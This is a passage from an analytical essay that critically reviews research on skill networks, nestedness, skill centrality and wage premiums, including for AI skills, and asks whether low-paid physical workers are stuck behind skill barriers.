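The team estimated how much each city relies on each skill by multiplying its number of workers in every occupation by that occupation's rating for that skill and adding up the results. Larger cities had higher cognitive shares. The slides give a correlation of 0.254 between a city's cognitive share and its median household income, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation. The examples include Yuma, Arizona, with a median household income of $41,000, Detroit with $52,000 and New York with $67,000.

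Even this weak relationship did not hold when Frank added controls. When he controlled for how many residents had each level of education, the sign reversed, and cities with higher cognitive shares had lower incomes than their education would predict. It reversed again, though less clearly, when he controlled for the mix of broad occupational groups. Cities with many graduates also have many socio-cognitive jobs, so a regression can't separate the two very well, and the negative sign may not mean much. But the results give no reason to think that socio-cognitive work raises a city's income beyond what its residents' education would predict.

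### Gaining skills close to the ones already in use

To test the prediction that new skills tend to be close to old ones, the team measured closeness with

proximity(j, s) = Σ_(s′ used by j) θ(s, s′) / Σ_(all s′) θ(s, s′)

A skill's proximity to an occupation is the fraction of the skill's total link strength that leads to skills the occupation already uses. In the invented example, waiters use dexterity and stamina. Half of the link strength of mathematics leads to dexterity, so its proximity to waiting tables is 0.5. Negotiation links only to mathematics, which waiters do not use, so its proximity is 0. The measure predicts that a waiter is more likely to gain mathematics next than negotiation.

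The team tried this on occupations, cities and workers. For each, they took the skills not yet in use at the first date, ranked them by proximity, and checked which had come into use by the second date. They compared this ranking with two simpler ones, one based on the raw O*NET rating and one on the ratio.

For occupations, the two dates were 2010 and 2015, and proximity gave the best predictions. Jobs therefore seem to add requirements close to the ones they already have. We can infer little from this about whether people can change jobs, although the pattern could help workers learn new skills without leaving their current ones.

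The main text reports success for cities too, but Frank's appendix describes those results as "not conclusive". The mix of skills in most cities hardly changed in five years, so there was little to predict. Proximity narrowly beat the simpler rankings in most versions of the test, but ranking skills from the lowest raw rating to the highest tended to work better still.

For workers, the team used the Current Population Survey to find 5,400 people who reported one occupation in 2014 and a different one a year later. Proximity was again the best predictor. In this test, though, "gaining a skill" means moving to an occupation that uses it, and nobody measured what these people could do before or after. A waiter who had studied engineering at night and then became a sales engineer would count as gaining mathematics on changing jobs, even if the waiter had known it for years. The test shows that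 people tend to move between occupations with related requirements, but not why they do. Frank, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Network constraints on worker mobility*, later found the same tendency using résumés as well as survey data.

### How far people move when they change jobs

Next the team looked at how the cognitive share changed when those 5,400 people changed occupation. They sorted people by the cognitive share of their old job and compared the actual moves with random moves in which common jobs were more likely to be picked.

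Some movement towards the middle is inevitable. Someone from the most physical sixth, with a share of 0.56, would on average gain 0.14 by choosing a new job at random, because the average job has a share of 0.70. Someone from the most cognitive sixth would lose about 0.15. Actual moves went in the same directions but were smaller for both groups, which is the study's evidence that people tend to stay on their own side of the divide.

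However, random choice is a very weak baseline, because it makes a roofer as likely as any other worker to become a dentist. Licences, location, contacts and personal preferences would make real moves shorter than random ones even if every skill were quick to learn.

The moves were not especially short, either. The starting shares had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.096. If people's new jobs had been unrelated to their old ones, the changes in share would have had a standard deviation of about 0.136, but it was 0.100. If the new jobs varied as much as the old, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.46 between the cognitive shares of a person's old and new jobs, so the old share predicts only about a fifth of the variation in the new one. One sixth of job changers raised their share by 0.15 on average, which equals the gap between the most physical sixth of starting jobs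 and the average job. Some of these large changes may be errors, since the survey can classify the same job differently from one year to the next. Taken at face value, though, the data show that people tended to move to jobs with similar shares, with many exceptions.

The test provides limited evidence about low-paid workers. It includes only people who changed occupation, but the workers most likely to be trapped are those who never do. It also tracks the cognitive share rather than pay. One of the real job changes Frank uses as examples is between mechanical tool setters, who earned $38,000, and mechanics' supervisors, who earned $66,000. A tool setter who becomes a supervisor earns much more without leaving mechanical work.

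### Who is stuck

The study's abstract and the MIT Media Lab blog post use "stuck" for different groups. The abstract describes low-skill workers as stuck with the skills that low-wage jobs use. In the blog post, people who rely on physical skills can move sideways among physical jobs, while workers "straddling between the two sets of skills" are stuck. According to the post, these workers have started moving towards better-paid work but have not reached it.

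The evidence for this second group is that employment bunches as the team had predicted. American employment peaks at three points on the scale of cognitive share, one for physical jobs, one for cognitive jobs and one in between. Frank found these peaks in every year from 2010 to 2015, in both small and large cities, and however finely he divided the scale.

That makes the middle hump a real feature of American employment, but a count of people at one moment can't show whether they are stuck there. The middle could stay crowded even if each person soon left, as long as others took their place. Testing this requires following the people in the middle over time to see whether they leave.

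The team's data on job changes do follow them, and the results go against the claim. People who started in the middle moved further along the scale than random choice would predict, while people at the two ends moved less far. The thesis contains opposite interpretations of this result. The main text says that workers are "unable to switch away" from occupations that rely equally on both kinds of skill, but the appendix says that the same workers are better able to move in either direction because of their "privileged starting location" between the clusters.

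The appendix's explanation fits the data better. The comparison covers only workers who changed occupation, so people in the middle may rarely leave but move far when they do. But the study doesn't report how often workers at each level change occupation, so its finding that workers get stuck between the clusters rests on the shape of the employment chart.

The appendix's interpretation would also change the practical advice. A training programme should help physical workers skip the jobs in the middle if those jobs are dead ends, but should send people there first if they are good starting points. In that case, a machine operator might do well to take a job that combines operating equipment with serving customers or doing paperwork, and move on from there.

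### What O*NET ratings can't show

Some of these problems come from the O*NET ratings and would affect any study that used them this way. O*NET rates jobs, not workers, so a network built from it can show that cleaning and accounting require very different skills, but not how many cleaners already have the skills to do accounting.

The labels are also broad, which can make two jobs look more similar than they are and can hide changes in what employers want. O*NET lists "installation" as a skill for both plumbers and software developers, but knowing how to install a boiler does not help someone install a server. "Programming" covered a software developer's work in the 1990s and still does, though employers now ask for particular languages and tools.

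Dividing by an occupation's total causes a subtler problem. Shares must add up to 100 per cent, so a job that is above average in some skills must be below average in others. A surgeon needs both dexterity and medical and scientific knowledge, but high ratings for knowledge reduce the share left for dexterity. The method therefore makes skills look somewhat opposed even when a job demands a lot of both. This probably makes the two clusters look further apart, though it doesn't determine which skills fall in each.

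Frank links skills that often occur together and describes them as complementary, either because having both makes a worker more productive or because they are easy to learn together. Frank says the measure does not depend on which is true. But skills also occur together for other reasons. Employers may ask for writing and mathematics because schools teach both and a degree is a convenient filter. A firefighter needs both stamina and a knowledge of public safety to handle an emergency, but neither necessarily makes the other more useful. Economists call two skills complementary when one raises the productivity of the other. Showing this would require comparing the output or pay of workers who have both skills with that of workers who have only one.

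Physical and socio-cognitive skills are rarely found together, and the reason affects what the network implies for a low-paid worker. If the skills are useless in combination, a warehouse worker who learns to negotiate gains little until they have many other skills too. But if employers have just never organised work to use both, the same worker might be unusually valuable to a firm that did.

None of the study's regressions tests whether pay grew faster in some occupations than in others. Frank compared the yearly maps and found that the skill network barely changed between 2010 and 2015. Frank suggests using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to extend the method to earlier years. Maps of 1980, 1990 and 2000 would show whether the two clusters were moving apart when American wages polarised in the 1990s.

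## Later skill maps and whether two clusters is the right picture

Since 2018, other researchers have mapped skills in different countries, using different skill lists and methods. They still tend to find physical skills in one group and social and cognitive skills in another. But some of these maps have a set of general skills between the two, which changes what a low-paid worker would need to learn.

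The closest check on the 2018 result is in the supplement to *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, by Hosseinioun, Neffke, Zhang and Youn. They applied the 2018 method to O*NET ratings from 2019, but left out work activities because these describe jobs rather than what workers can do. They again found two clusters, one cognitive and one mostly physical, so the split doesn't depend on mixing tasks with skills. The skills most occupations need, such as reading and critical thinking, were in the middle of the map.

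Lee, Jeong and Lee mapped 120 skills across 872 occupations and found three groups rather than two, with general skills at the core. Chinese data do show two clusters, but the skills that link them differ from the American ones, so the best skills for moving between clusters may depend on the country.

### General skills in the middle

Hosseinioun and colleagues also used 120 skills. They sorted the skills by how many occupations need each one and at what level, without considering whether the skill was physical or cognitive.

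| Group | Number of skills | Average level required (0 to 7) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31 | 3.4 | Reading comprehension, speaking, critical thinking |
| Intermediate | 43 | 2.4 | Negotiation, mathematics, manual dexterity |
| Specific | 46 | 1.2 | Programming, medicine, repairing, stamina |

Most of the general skills involve reading, speaking or reasoning, although the most widely needed one is near vision. The team chose three groups partly by judgement, because three standard tests for the best number of groups gave two, three and four.

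Most jobs, including entry-level ones, need general skills at level 2 or higher, so jobs differ mainly in how much of these skills they need. A cleaner and a hospital manager both have to understand instructions and notice problems, but the manager has to do so at a much higher level. The two-cluster map doesn't show this difference because it records only whether a skill makes up an unusually large share of a job's ratings.

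### Which skill comes first

The links in the 2018 map have no direction, so they can show that mathematics is close to programming but not whether one builds on the other. Hosseinioun and colleagues turned the links into arrows to find out which skills build on which others.

Let p(A | B) be the share of the occupations needing skill B that also need skill A. The team draws an arrow from A to B when p(A | B) is much larger than p(B | A). For example, they count 284 of 968 occupations as needing mathematics and 29 as needing programming. Suppose that 25 need both. Then

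p(mathematics | programming) = 25 / 29 = 86 per cent

p(programming | mathematics) = 25 / 284 = 9 per cent

and the arrow runs from mathematics to programming.

Two skills can also overlap by chance. If mathematics and programming were unrelated, we would expect about 284 × 29 / 968 = 8.5 occupations to need both. The team keeps a link only if the overlap is at least 4.75 standard deviations above the expected number, which here means 20 or more occupations. The finished map has 115 skills and 1,796 arrows. One chain runs from deductive and inductive reasoning through mathematics to programming, and another from oral expression to negotiation.

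The test for chance is essential because even unrelated skills usually have unequal probabilities. *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the article, stated that the two probabilities would be equal for unrelated skills, but a referee pointed out that the formula was wrong. If mathematics and programming were unrelated, about 29 per cent of programming occupations would need mathematics, while only 3 per cent of mathematics occupations would need programming. The map doesn't seem to rely on the formula, since the test for chance removes unrelated pairs first.

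A more important consequence of the method is that every arrow runs from a more common skill to a rarer one. Both probabilities have the same numerator, the number of occupations that need both skills, so the larger probability is always the one with the smaller denominator, which belongs to the rarer skill. The overlap between two skills determines whether there is an arrow but not which way it points.

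So general skills appear as the foundation for specific ones largely because of how the team defined the arrows. The informative result is which rare skills share occupations with the general ones.

### Nested and un-nested skills

To measure that, the team borrowed an idea from ecology. A group of islands is nested if whatever lives on the islands with fewer species also lives on those with more. Similarly, skills are nested if the occupations that need a rare skill also need the more common ones. This invented example has three nested skills and one that doesn't fit the pattern.

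| | English | Mathematics | Programming | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountant | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Receptionist | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mechanic | No | No | No | Yes |

The only job that needs programming also needs mathematics, and both jobs that need mathematics also need English. Repairing does not fit this pattern, because the mechanic needs repairing but none of the other skills.

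The team gives each skill s a score for how well it fits the pattern:

c(s) = (N − average N*) / standard deviation of N*

N is the nestedness of the real table. To get N*, the team randomly reassigns the skill to the same number of occupations and measures nestedness again, repeating this 5,000 times. In the example, moving programming to a random job would usually make the table less nested, so its score is positive. Three of the four jobs need English, so moving repairing would usually make the table more nested, and its score is negative. The team calls skills with positive scores nested and skills with negative scores un-nested.

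All 31 general skills have positive scores. Of the specific skills, 18 are nested, including programming, medicine, biology and fine arts. The other 28 are un-nested, including repairing, stamina, night vision and food production. The intermediate skills also split. Negotiation and mathematics fall on the nested side, and manual dexterity and transportation on the un-nested side.

The resulting structure is closer to a hierarchy than to two separate clusters. General skills are at the base, most specialised cognitive skills build on them, and most physical skills are only loosely connected to the rest.

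### What each group of skills pays

Across 663 occupations, those needing more of the nested specific skills pay more, and those needing more of the un-nested ones pay less, much as in the 2018 results. But the results change when Hosseinioun and colleagues compare occupations that need the same level of general skills.

| Difference in pay for one extra level of | Without adjustment | With general skills held constant |
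|---|---|---|
| Nested specific skills | +65% | +11% |
| Un-nested specific skills | −16% | +12% |

The supplement gives these estimates as logarithms, apparently to base 10, which convert to the percentages in the table. One extra level is a large increase, because occupations need specific skills at an average level of only 1.2.

Most of the premium for nested skills disappears, and the penalty for un-nested skills becomes a premium of about the same size. In its replies to the referees, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, the team explains this with the example of a plumber. A plumber who is better at repairs should earn more than a worse one. But jobs that involve a lot of repairing usually need less reading and reasoning than office jobs, so a simple comparison makes repair skills appear to lower pay.

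If that is right, employers do value physical skills, and physical jobs pay badly because they need few general skills. But within broad occupational groups, un-nested skills went with higher pay only in professional occupations and skilled trades, so a cleaning job that needs more stamina may not pay better than other cleaning jobs.

General skills are a much better guide to pay than the balance between cognitive and physical skills. On their own, they account for 62 per cent of the variation in pay across 789 occupations, whereas Frank's cognitive share accounted for about 15 to 17 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different ratings, years and measures of pay, but it fits Frank's finding that a job's total demands predicted pay better than its cognitive share did. The result also held when the team excluded 75 management and administrative occupations, so managers'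 high pay doesn't fully explain it.

However, general skills may partly stand in for schooling. An occupation's education, experience and training requirements together account for 64.5 per cent of the variation in pay, slightly more than general skills do. Adding general skills to those three raises the figure only to 68.6 per cent. Holding the three constant instead of general skills reduces the premium for nested specific skills to about 10 per cent per level, almost the same as in the table. We therefore can't tell from these data whether employers pay for the general skills themselves or for the qualifications that usually come with them.

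The pay results also depend on which skills are in the regression. When the team included all five groups, neither kind of specific skill had a clear effect on pay. Nested intermediate skills, such as negotiation and mathematics, still went with about 23 per cent more pay per level, so general skills are not the only ones linked to higher pay.

Under the skill-barrier argument, workers in physical jobs seem to need general skills to move into better-paid work. But a machine operator may already read and reason well in a job that hardly requires it. In that case, a course in critical thinking would do little to help the operator move.

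### The order of using skills and the order of learning them

Calling a skill a foundation suggests that people have to learn it first. One referee objected that the map can't show this. The map is based on the skills that occupations require, so at best it shows which skills people need in order to use others at work. People may learn those skills in a different order.

An arrow between two skills may not show the order in which people have to learn them. The team counts biology in 152 occupations and medicine in 108, so if the overlap is large enough, the arrow runs from biology to medicine, which is also a sensible order for learning them. Philosophy and theology count in 102 occupations, and history and archaeology in 52. A large enough overlap would produce an arrow from philosophy and theology to history and archaeology, even though nobody has to study theology before archaeology.

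In reply, the researchers accepted that they could not observe what individual workers learn, or when. They mentioned a preliminary survey of employees that fitted their view but left it out of the article. Instead, they pointed to a collection of 20 million résumés, in which people tended to move to jobs needing more general and nested skills, especially over their first five job changes. This trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's jobs. The referee found these results encouraging.

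They show that careers tend to follow the arrows, but the team inferred people's skills from their jobs, as the 2018 study did. It also dropped jobs that lasted less than a year to remove errors, such as a janitor who seemingly became a chief executive within months. This probably removed many real low-paid jobs too, since such jobs are often short.

The article also follows registered nurses who become nurse practitioners, a job that pays better and requires more science and more general skills. About 82 per cent of the nurse practitioners in the résumés had started as registered nurses. But American nurse practitioners must qualify as registered nurses first, so licensing would produce this sequence whatever order people learn the skills in.

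The evidence about English is more relevant to low-paid workers. Using the Current Population Survey, the team compared white workers with three groups of Hispanic workers: those who had arrived in the United States within the past year, those who had arrived earlier and those born there. The newest arrivals had jobs with the lowest levels of general and nested skills and the highest levels of un-nested ones. Their gap with white workers was especially large in nested skills that depend on language, such as programming and managing finances.

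This fits the idea that weak English keeps people out of jobs that build on it. However, the team guessed people's English from where they were born and when they arrived, and their other skills from their jobs. A programmer from Mexico who took a kitchen job in Texas would count as having a cook's skills. The obstacle might be English, a visa or an employer who doesn't recognise a foreign degree, so the comparison can't show that people hadn't learned the more specialised skills.

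The published article makes a stronger claim on this point than the draft, which says that what happens to individual workers is "inferred rather than directly measured". The article acknowledges that the arrows could partly come from what firms require as people gain seniority, but it concludes that they reflect the order of learning. It argues that learning takes effort, so people would not acquire advanced skills unless they needed them. That may explain why people learn to program only when they want a programming job, but it doesn't show that they had to learn mathematics first.

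### Physical skills under another name

A second referee asked whether "un-nested" was just a new word for "physical". The un-nested skills were overwhelmingly physical ones, such as dexterity, depth perception and steady hands. They also seemed to build on one another, for example with visualisation leading to perceptual speed, then quality control, then choosing equipment. The referee suggested that they formed a nest of their own, which looked shallower only because O*NET lists fewer physical skills.

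In an exchange with a referee published by Nature Human Behaviour, the authors agreed that the un-nested skills are "mostly physical skills" and that it is not news that these pay less. They argued that their contribution was finding the division from the pattern of job requirements alone, without first labelling skills as physical or cognitive. The referee accepted this but still doubted that the article needed the idea of nestedness.

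The authors also argued that their score distinguishes between skills of the same kind, as well as separating the two kinds. Their example was programming and fine arts, which are both nested, but programming has the higher score and pays more. This one pair, chosen because another referee had asked about it, is weak evidence that the score explains pay among cognitive skills.

The objection about O*NET's list is harder to dismiss. A skill gets a positive score if it fits the overall pattern, and most of the skills that set that pattern are cognitive. If O*NET had divided physical work as finely as it divides reading, writing and reasoning, more chains would link physical skills, and some of those skills might fit the pattern better. The authors replied that the result doesn't depend on the number of skills, but they tested this by shuffling skills across occupations without changing the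 list itself.

The low score for repairing therefore means that jobs involving repairs often don't require the most common skills. It doesn't mean that repairing is easy to learn or offers no room to advance. A mechanic may spend years progressing from simple faults to complicated ones, and O*NET would record this only as a higher level of a few skills.

### Whether the groups are moving apart

Hosseinioun and colleagues compared O*NET's 2005 and 2019 editions and found that job requirements had become more nested on all four measures they used.

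| Measure | 2005 | 2019 | More nested when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard score | 438.67 | 356.4 | Lower |
| Temperature | 40.07 | 31.89 | Lower |
| NODF | 39.06 | 41.72 | Higher |
| Overlap index | 573,873 | 651,030 | Higher |

The first two measures count departures from a perfectly nested table in different ways. The other two measure how far the occupations needing rarer skills fall within those needing more common ones. The changes range from about 7 per cent for NODF to about 20 per cent for temperature, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

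Most of the new arrows were among nested skills, and almost none ran from general skills to un-nested skills. Over the same period, jobs came to require higher levels of general skills and lower levels of un-nested ones.

Some of this may come from changes in the database. According to a caveat in the supplement, O*NET added skill ratings between 2005 and 2019 for many occupations in computing, engineering, health, management and business. These occupations probably rely heavily on nested skills, so adding them could make the map more nested even if no job had changed. The overlap index is also a count, so it tends to rise with the number of occupations.

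The article's one result about a change in pay is that the reward for general skills was higher in 2019 than in 2005. A growing reward wouldn't by itself produce wage polarisation. Low-paid jobs generally need the least general skill, so their pay should fall further behind that of middle-paid jobs.

Althobaiti and colleagues, whose work the Max Planck summary describes, traced the tasks in American jobs over seven decades and report growing polarisation between cognitive and physical work. Unlike the comparison of 2005 with 2019, their study covers the 1990s, when American wages did polarise. It isn't a fully independent check on the 2018 study, since Alabdulkareem, Frank and Rahwan worked on both.

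A growing separation between jobs would also fit the routine-biased account. Suppose a warehouse employed stock clerks who moved goods and kept records, and software then took over the records. The remaining jobs would be more physical, while the people managing the software would do more cognitive work. The map would show the two groups moving apart, but automation would be the cause. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to show that jobs separated even where little routine work disappeared.

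Cantillan and Bucca's finding that physical requirements tend to spread to worse-paid occupations suggests another way the groups could separate. It also fits the fall in demand for un-nested skills, if better-paid jobs are losing physical requirements while worse-paid ones are gaining them. But requirements can spread between occupations without workers moving between them, so the same people may still be doing the jobs that changed.

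### What changes with the method

The position of scientific and technical skills depends on the method. Physics, chemistry and technology design were in the sensory-physical cluster of the 2018 map, but they are classified as nested in the newer one, and this fits their pay and schooling better. Hosseinioun and colleagues also tried classifying the 89 intermediate and specific skills by how closely their ratings rise and fall with those of general skills. Four skills changed category, including food production and building and construction, which both became nested.

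The distance between the groups also depends on the method. When the team redrew the 2018 network with 2019 data, the original cut-off left several skills with no links, so they had to include weaker links. When they varied the settings of their own map, one set of specialised skills always stayed close to the general skills, while another was more loosely attached.

American job ratings therefore reliably separate skills like stamina and dexterity from skills like negotiation and persuasion. It is much less certain that few skills lie between the two groups. On the 2018 map, a warehouse worker who wants an office job seems to need a new set of skills. On the newer maps, the worker may mostly need to get better at reading, speaking and solving problems, which the warehouse job already requires to some extent.

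## Whether central skills pay more

In Stephany and Teutloff's version of the skill-barrier argument, low-paid workers have skills that are far from the central ones, which they struggle to acquire. This can explain their low pay only if central skills lead to better-paid work. Several studies have found that they do, but almost every study measures centrality differently, and by some measures the most central skills are associated with lower pay.

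### Three ways for a skill to be central

Let w(s, s′) be the strength of the link between two skills, such as the number of projects that use both. The simplest measure of a skill's centrality, often called degree, is its number of links:

k(s) = the number of skills s′ for which w(s, s′) > 0

A second measure adds up the strength of those links:

t(s) = Σ_s′ w(s, s′)

A third looks at what the linked skills are worth. If p(s′) is the extra pay that goes with skill s′, the average for the skills linked to s is

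v(s) = Σ_(s′ linked to s) p(s′) / k(s)

Suppose projects on a small freelancing website use only five skills. Two projects combine writing with design, two with data entry, two with statistics and two with the programming language Python. Another ten combine Python with statistics. The pay premiums are invented.

| Skill | Pay premium | Number of links | Total strength | Average premium of linked skills |
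|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6% | 4 | 8 | 15% |
| Python | 30% | 2 | 12 | 13% |
| Statistics | 20% | 2 | 12 | 18% |
| Design | 10% | 1 | 2 | 6% |
| Data entry | 0% | 1 | 2 | 6% |

Which skill is most central depends on the measure. Writing ranks first by number of links, Python and statistics tie for first by total strength, and statistics ranks first by the value of its neighbours. Someone advised to "learn a central skill" could therefore choose a writing course or a statistics course, and the writing course would lead to much lower pay.

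The third measure is also calculated partly from pay. If it predicts pay, this would show that well-paid skills tend to appear together, which could be true even if a skill's position in the network had no effect on its pay. Total strength is calculated without pay, but it did not reliably identify well-paid skills in the 2018 map, where programming and medicine ranked near the bottom.

### Central skills in occupations and cities

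In *Impacts of Skill Centrality on Regional Economic Productivity and Occupational Income*, Waters, Shutters and Ferraz de Arruda (2022) used data from 384 American metropolitan areas to link skills that tend to occur in the same places. They scored each skill on three centrality measures and combined the scores for each occupation and each area. Occupations with more central skills had higher salaries, and areas with more central skills were more productive.

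Two skills can be linked in this way without anyone using them together. Large cities have both patent lawyers and heart surgeons, so patent law and surgery could be strongly linked even though hardly anybody practises both. A skill may appear central because it is common in large cities, where pay and productivity tend to be higher anyway. As with Frank's comparison of cities, differences in education might also explain the result.

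By contrast, in a study of individual workers, *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026) found that people with more specialised and less central skills tended to be in better-paid occupations. They used the LinkedIn profiles of about 2.4 million Americans. Like Hosseinioun and colleagues, they drew arrows from broader skills to more specialised ones. They measured a skill's centrality as the share of all skills that can be reached from it by following the arrows, so the most central skills are the most general.

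This seems to conflict with the finding that general skills account for most of the variation in pay between occupations. Differences in the data may explain why. O*NET rates how much of each general skill a job needs, but a LinkedIn profile only shows whether someone lists a skill, and people who list mostly broad skills may have few specialised ones to add. Carpanelli and colleagues also measured how specialised a skill is relative to others in the same field, so they compared programming skills with other programming skills.

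Their result fits better with Frank and colleagues' finding that wages rose when people moved to jobs less embedded in their city's network of occupations.

### What a skill is worth to a freelancer

Stephany and Teutloff estimated a price for each of 962 skills. Their data come from a large online freelancing platform that asked not to be named. They cover 49,884 projects that 25,170 American freelancers completed between 2014 and 2022. Most projects lasted a week or less, and the median worker earned $25 an hour. The platform lists the skills each project needs, so the data can show pay differences between projects in the same occupation, which an occupational average would hide.

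They ran a separate regression for every skill:

log(wage_k) = β0 + β1 × year_k + β2 × occupation_k + β3 × experience_k + β4 × skill_jk + e_k

Here wage_k is the hourly pay for project k, experience is the number of projects the worker had already done, and skill_jk is 1 if the project needs skill j and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β4 is the skill's premium. If it is 0.08, projects that need the skill pay about 8 per cent more than those that don't, after adjusting for the year, the worker's experience and the type of work (12 broad categories).

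Because each regression includes only one skill, the skill's estimated premium also reflects the value of whatever usually comes with it. If a project needs both Python and machine learning, its high wage raises the estimated premium for both. The estimates therefore don't show how much learning Python alone would raise a programmer's pay.

Stephany and Teutloff tried to explain why some skills have higher premiums than others. They counted each skill's complements, meaning the skills that appear in the same projects, and measured how evenly the skill was spread among them. In the five-skill example, writing gets the top score for diversity because it appears equally often with all four other skills. Python scores lower because it mostly appears with statistics. The researchers also averaged the premiums of each skill's three closest complements.

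| Measures added to the regression, in order | Variation in premiums accounted for |
|---|---|
| Numbers of workers offering the skill and projects needing it | 5% |
| Which group of skills it belongs to | 10% |
| Number of complements | 21% |
| Diversity of complements | 39% |
| Value of the closest complements | 46% |

Diversity adds the most, although how much each measure adds depends partly on the order in which they are added. In the regression with all the measures, a skill whose closest complements have premiums 10 percentage points higher tends to have a premium 7.6 points higher. If the regression uses natural logarithms, doubling the number of complements is associated with a premium about 5.5 points higher.

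Supply and demand also matter, but less than the article's wording suggests. The coefficient implies that a 1 per cent increase in the number of workers lowers a skill's value by about 0.27 percentage points. The article gives the figure as 27 points, which would eliminate most premiums.

The result for the value of complements could partly be an artefact, since two skills used in the same well-paid projects would both get high premiums. To avoid this, Stephany and Teutloff calculated the complements' premiums only from projects that did not use the original skill. That removes the direct overlap, but Python and statistics may still both look valuable for a shared reason, such as often being used with machine learning.

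### Combining skills from different areas

The same algorithm that divided skills into two clusters in the 2018 study divided those on the platform into seven: finance and law, software, marketing, design, audio and video, writing, and administration. Finance and legal skills had the highest premiums on average, and administrative skills had the lowest.

Stephany and Teutloff assigned each worker to the skill group that contained most of the worker's skills, then estimated what every skill was worth to workers in each group. A skill was generally worth more to workers outside its own group. Software skills were about seven times as valuable to marketing workers as to software workers, and ten times as valuable to finance and legal workers. These ratios suggest that a marketer gains more from learning to program than a programmer gains from learning another programming language, but they can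 make a modest gain look large, because a 7 per cent gain is seven times a 1 per cent gain.

Katharine Anderson reached a similar conclusion in an earlier network study of freelancers' skills. According to *New tool can help job searchers better position themselves in market* (2017), a news release about her research, the highest wages probably go to workers who can combine diverse skills to fill a gap in the market. The skills have to be useful together. For example, a programmer who can also design could build a whole app, while one who can also translate Korean might rarely find a project that needed both skills.

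Data on ordinary jobs partly support this. In *Mapping job fitness and skill coherence into wages*, Aufiero, De Marzo and colleagues (2024) used 68 kinds of skill and knowledge from O*NET to calculate the coherence of each American occupation, meaning how closely related its skills are to one another on average. No occupation with a coherence above about 0.45 paid more than about $60,000 a year. Among occupations with lower coherence, pay ranged from about $30,000 to $200,000.

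But manual jobs paid less than about $70,000 no matter how unrelated their skills were, and only jobs that Aufiero and colleagues classed as abstract reached the highest wages. A mixture of skills seems to pay well mainly in work that already relies on reasoning, so results from freelancers may not apply to warehouse workers or cooks.

The coherence result also overlaps with the routine-biased account, since clerical and production jobs tend to need closely related skills. Pay in these jobs could be low because the skills they need are too similar, because demand for the work has fallen, or both.

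### What AI skills pay

Stephany and Teutloff used AI skills to test their explanation. The average premium for these skills was 21 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for all skills. AI skills also had more complements than average, and those complements were more diverse and had much higher premiums. Demand for AI skills was high relative to supply.

The premium varied widely between skills. It was 40 per cent for machine learning and 27 per cent for deep learning, but 8 per cent for the programming language Python and 5 per cent for Java, another such language. Stephany and Teutloff describe Python as a hub that combines with many valuable skills, yet its premium was no higher than the average skill's. Being well connected therefore can't be the whole reason AI skills pay well. Scarcity probably matters too. The premium for deep learning rose between 2015–2018 and 2019–2022, as demand grew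 faster than the number of workers offering it.

Those data end in 2022, just as generative AI was arriving, and newer studies mostly use job advertisements. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 10 million British postings, which found that jobs asking for AI skills advertised salaries 23 per cent higher on average. In *Pay and Beyond*, Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2025) studied about 10 million American vacancies from 2018 to 2025 and found that the premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms after late 2022. AI jobs were also more likely to offer remote work and parental leave, so the higher pay did not simply make up for worse conditions.

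The premium is much smaller when researchers compare very similar jobs. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, used 53 million American job postings from 2020 to 2024 to compare jobs in the same detailed occupation, industry, firm, county and year. Skills for developing AI tools added about 9 per cent to advertised pay, and skills for using them about 4 per cent.

Both kinds of estimate have limits. The larger ones partly reflect that AI jobs are often in well-paid occupations and at firms that pay everyone more. The smaller ones remove those effects, but they also remove any gain from moving into a better occupation, which is the gain the skill-barrier argument is about. For example, the 9 per cent figure leaves out what an office cleaner might gain by learning to build AI tools and moving to a better-paid occupation.

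Koll and colleagues also looked at all skills that were rare in 2010 and 2011 but spread later. These added about 6 per cent to advertised pay in managerial and professional jobs, and about 2 per cent in clerical and elementary jobs, a category of simple, low-paid work. That pattern would widen the gap between the top and everyone else, but it would not produce wage polarisation, because elementary jobs gain nothing relative to clerical ones. The effect on average pay is also small so far, because employers asked for a new skill in only about one in ten postings in 2024. Even if they did so in a third of managerial postings, a 6 per cent premium would raise average managerial pay by only 2 per cent.

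### Why a premium does not show that anyone is stuck

A freelancing platform is a poor place to study workers who are confined to physical jobs, because it sells only work that people can do remotely. Stephany and Teutloff acknowledge that most manual occupations are missing from their data. Their lowest-paid group does administrative work, so they can show that finance skills pay more than administrative ones, but they have almost no information about kitchen or warehouse workers who would have to change jobs to use either.

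The platform also lacks some of the obstacles in the wider labour market. Freelancers there don't need the licences that doctors and lawyers must have, and they work alone. In a company, a mechanic who can't negotiate may work with a sales manager who can, so the value of learning to negotiate depends on colleagues' skills.

The people who learn central skills may also differ from those who don't. In *Skills and Earnings*, a review of research on skills and pay, Woessmann (2024) traces skills to innate traits, family and social surroundings, formal education, and work. Someone with a talent for mathematics who went to a good school will probably find Python easier to learn, and would probably earn more than others even without knowing it. Stephany and Teutloff adjust for the number of projects a worker has completed, but they have no data on age or education. They describe their results as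 an association and do not claim that complementarity causes higher pay.

Job advertisements have a similar weakness, since a firm that asks for AI skills may also want a stronger candidate in other ways. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) deals with this through an experiment that generated CVs with and without AI skills and recorded which candidates recruiters would interview. Listing AI skills improved a candidate's chances, and certificates generally added little beyond the candidate's own claim. This is good evidence that recruiters value the skills, but the experiment measured interviews rather than pay and did not involve anyone learning the skills.

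Even if the skill caused the entire premium, that would not show that other workers can't acquire it. Deep learning could pay well because most people can't learn it, because courses are expensive, or because demand rose faster than workers could train. If time is the only obstacle, a high premium should attract new workers and then shrink, whereas it should last if most workers can't acquire the skill. But a shrinking premium would not show that low-paid workers can learn the skill, because the newcomers might all be programmers who already knew Python.

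## Records of job changes

If workers in low-paid physical jobs can't acquire the skills that better jobs need, most of them should still be in low-paid work years later. American records show that most are. The records show much less about why, because they don't distinguish between workers who lacked the skills to leave, lacked a degree that employers wanted or preferred to stay.

### How many people leave low-paid work

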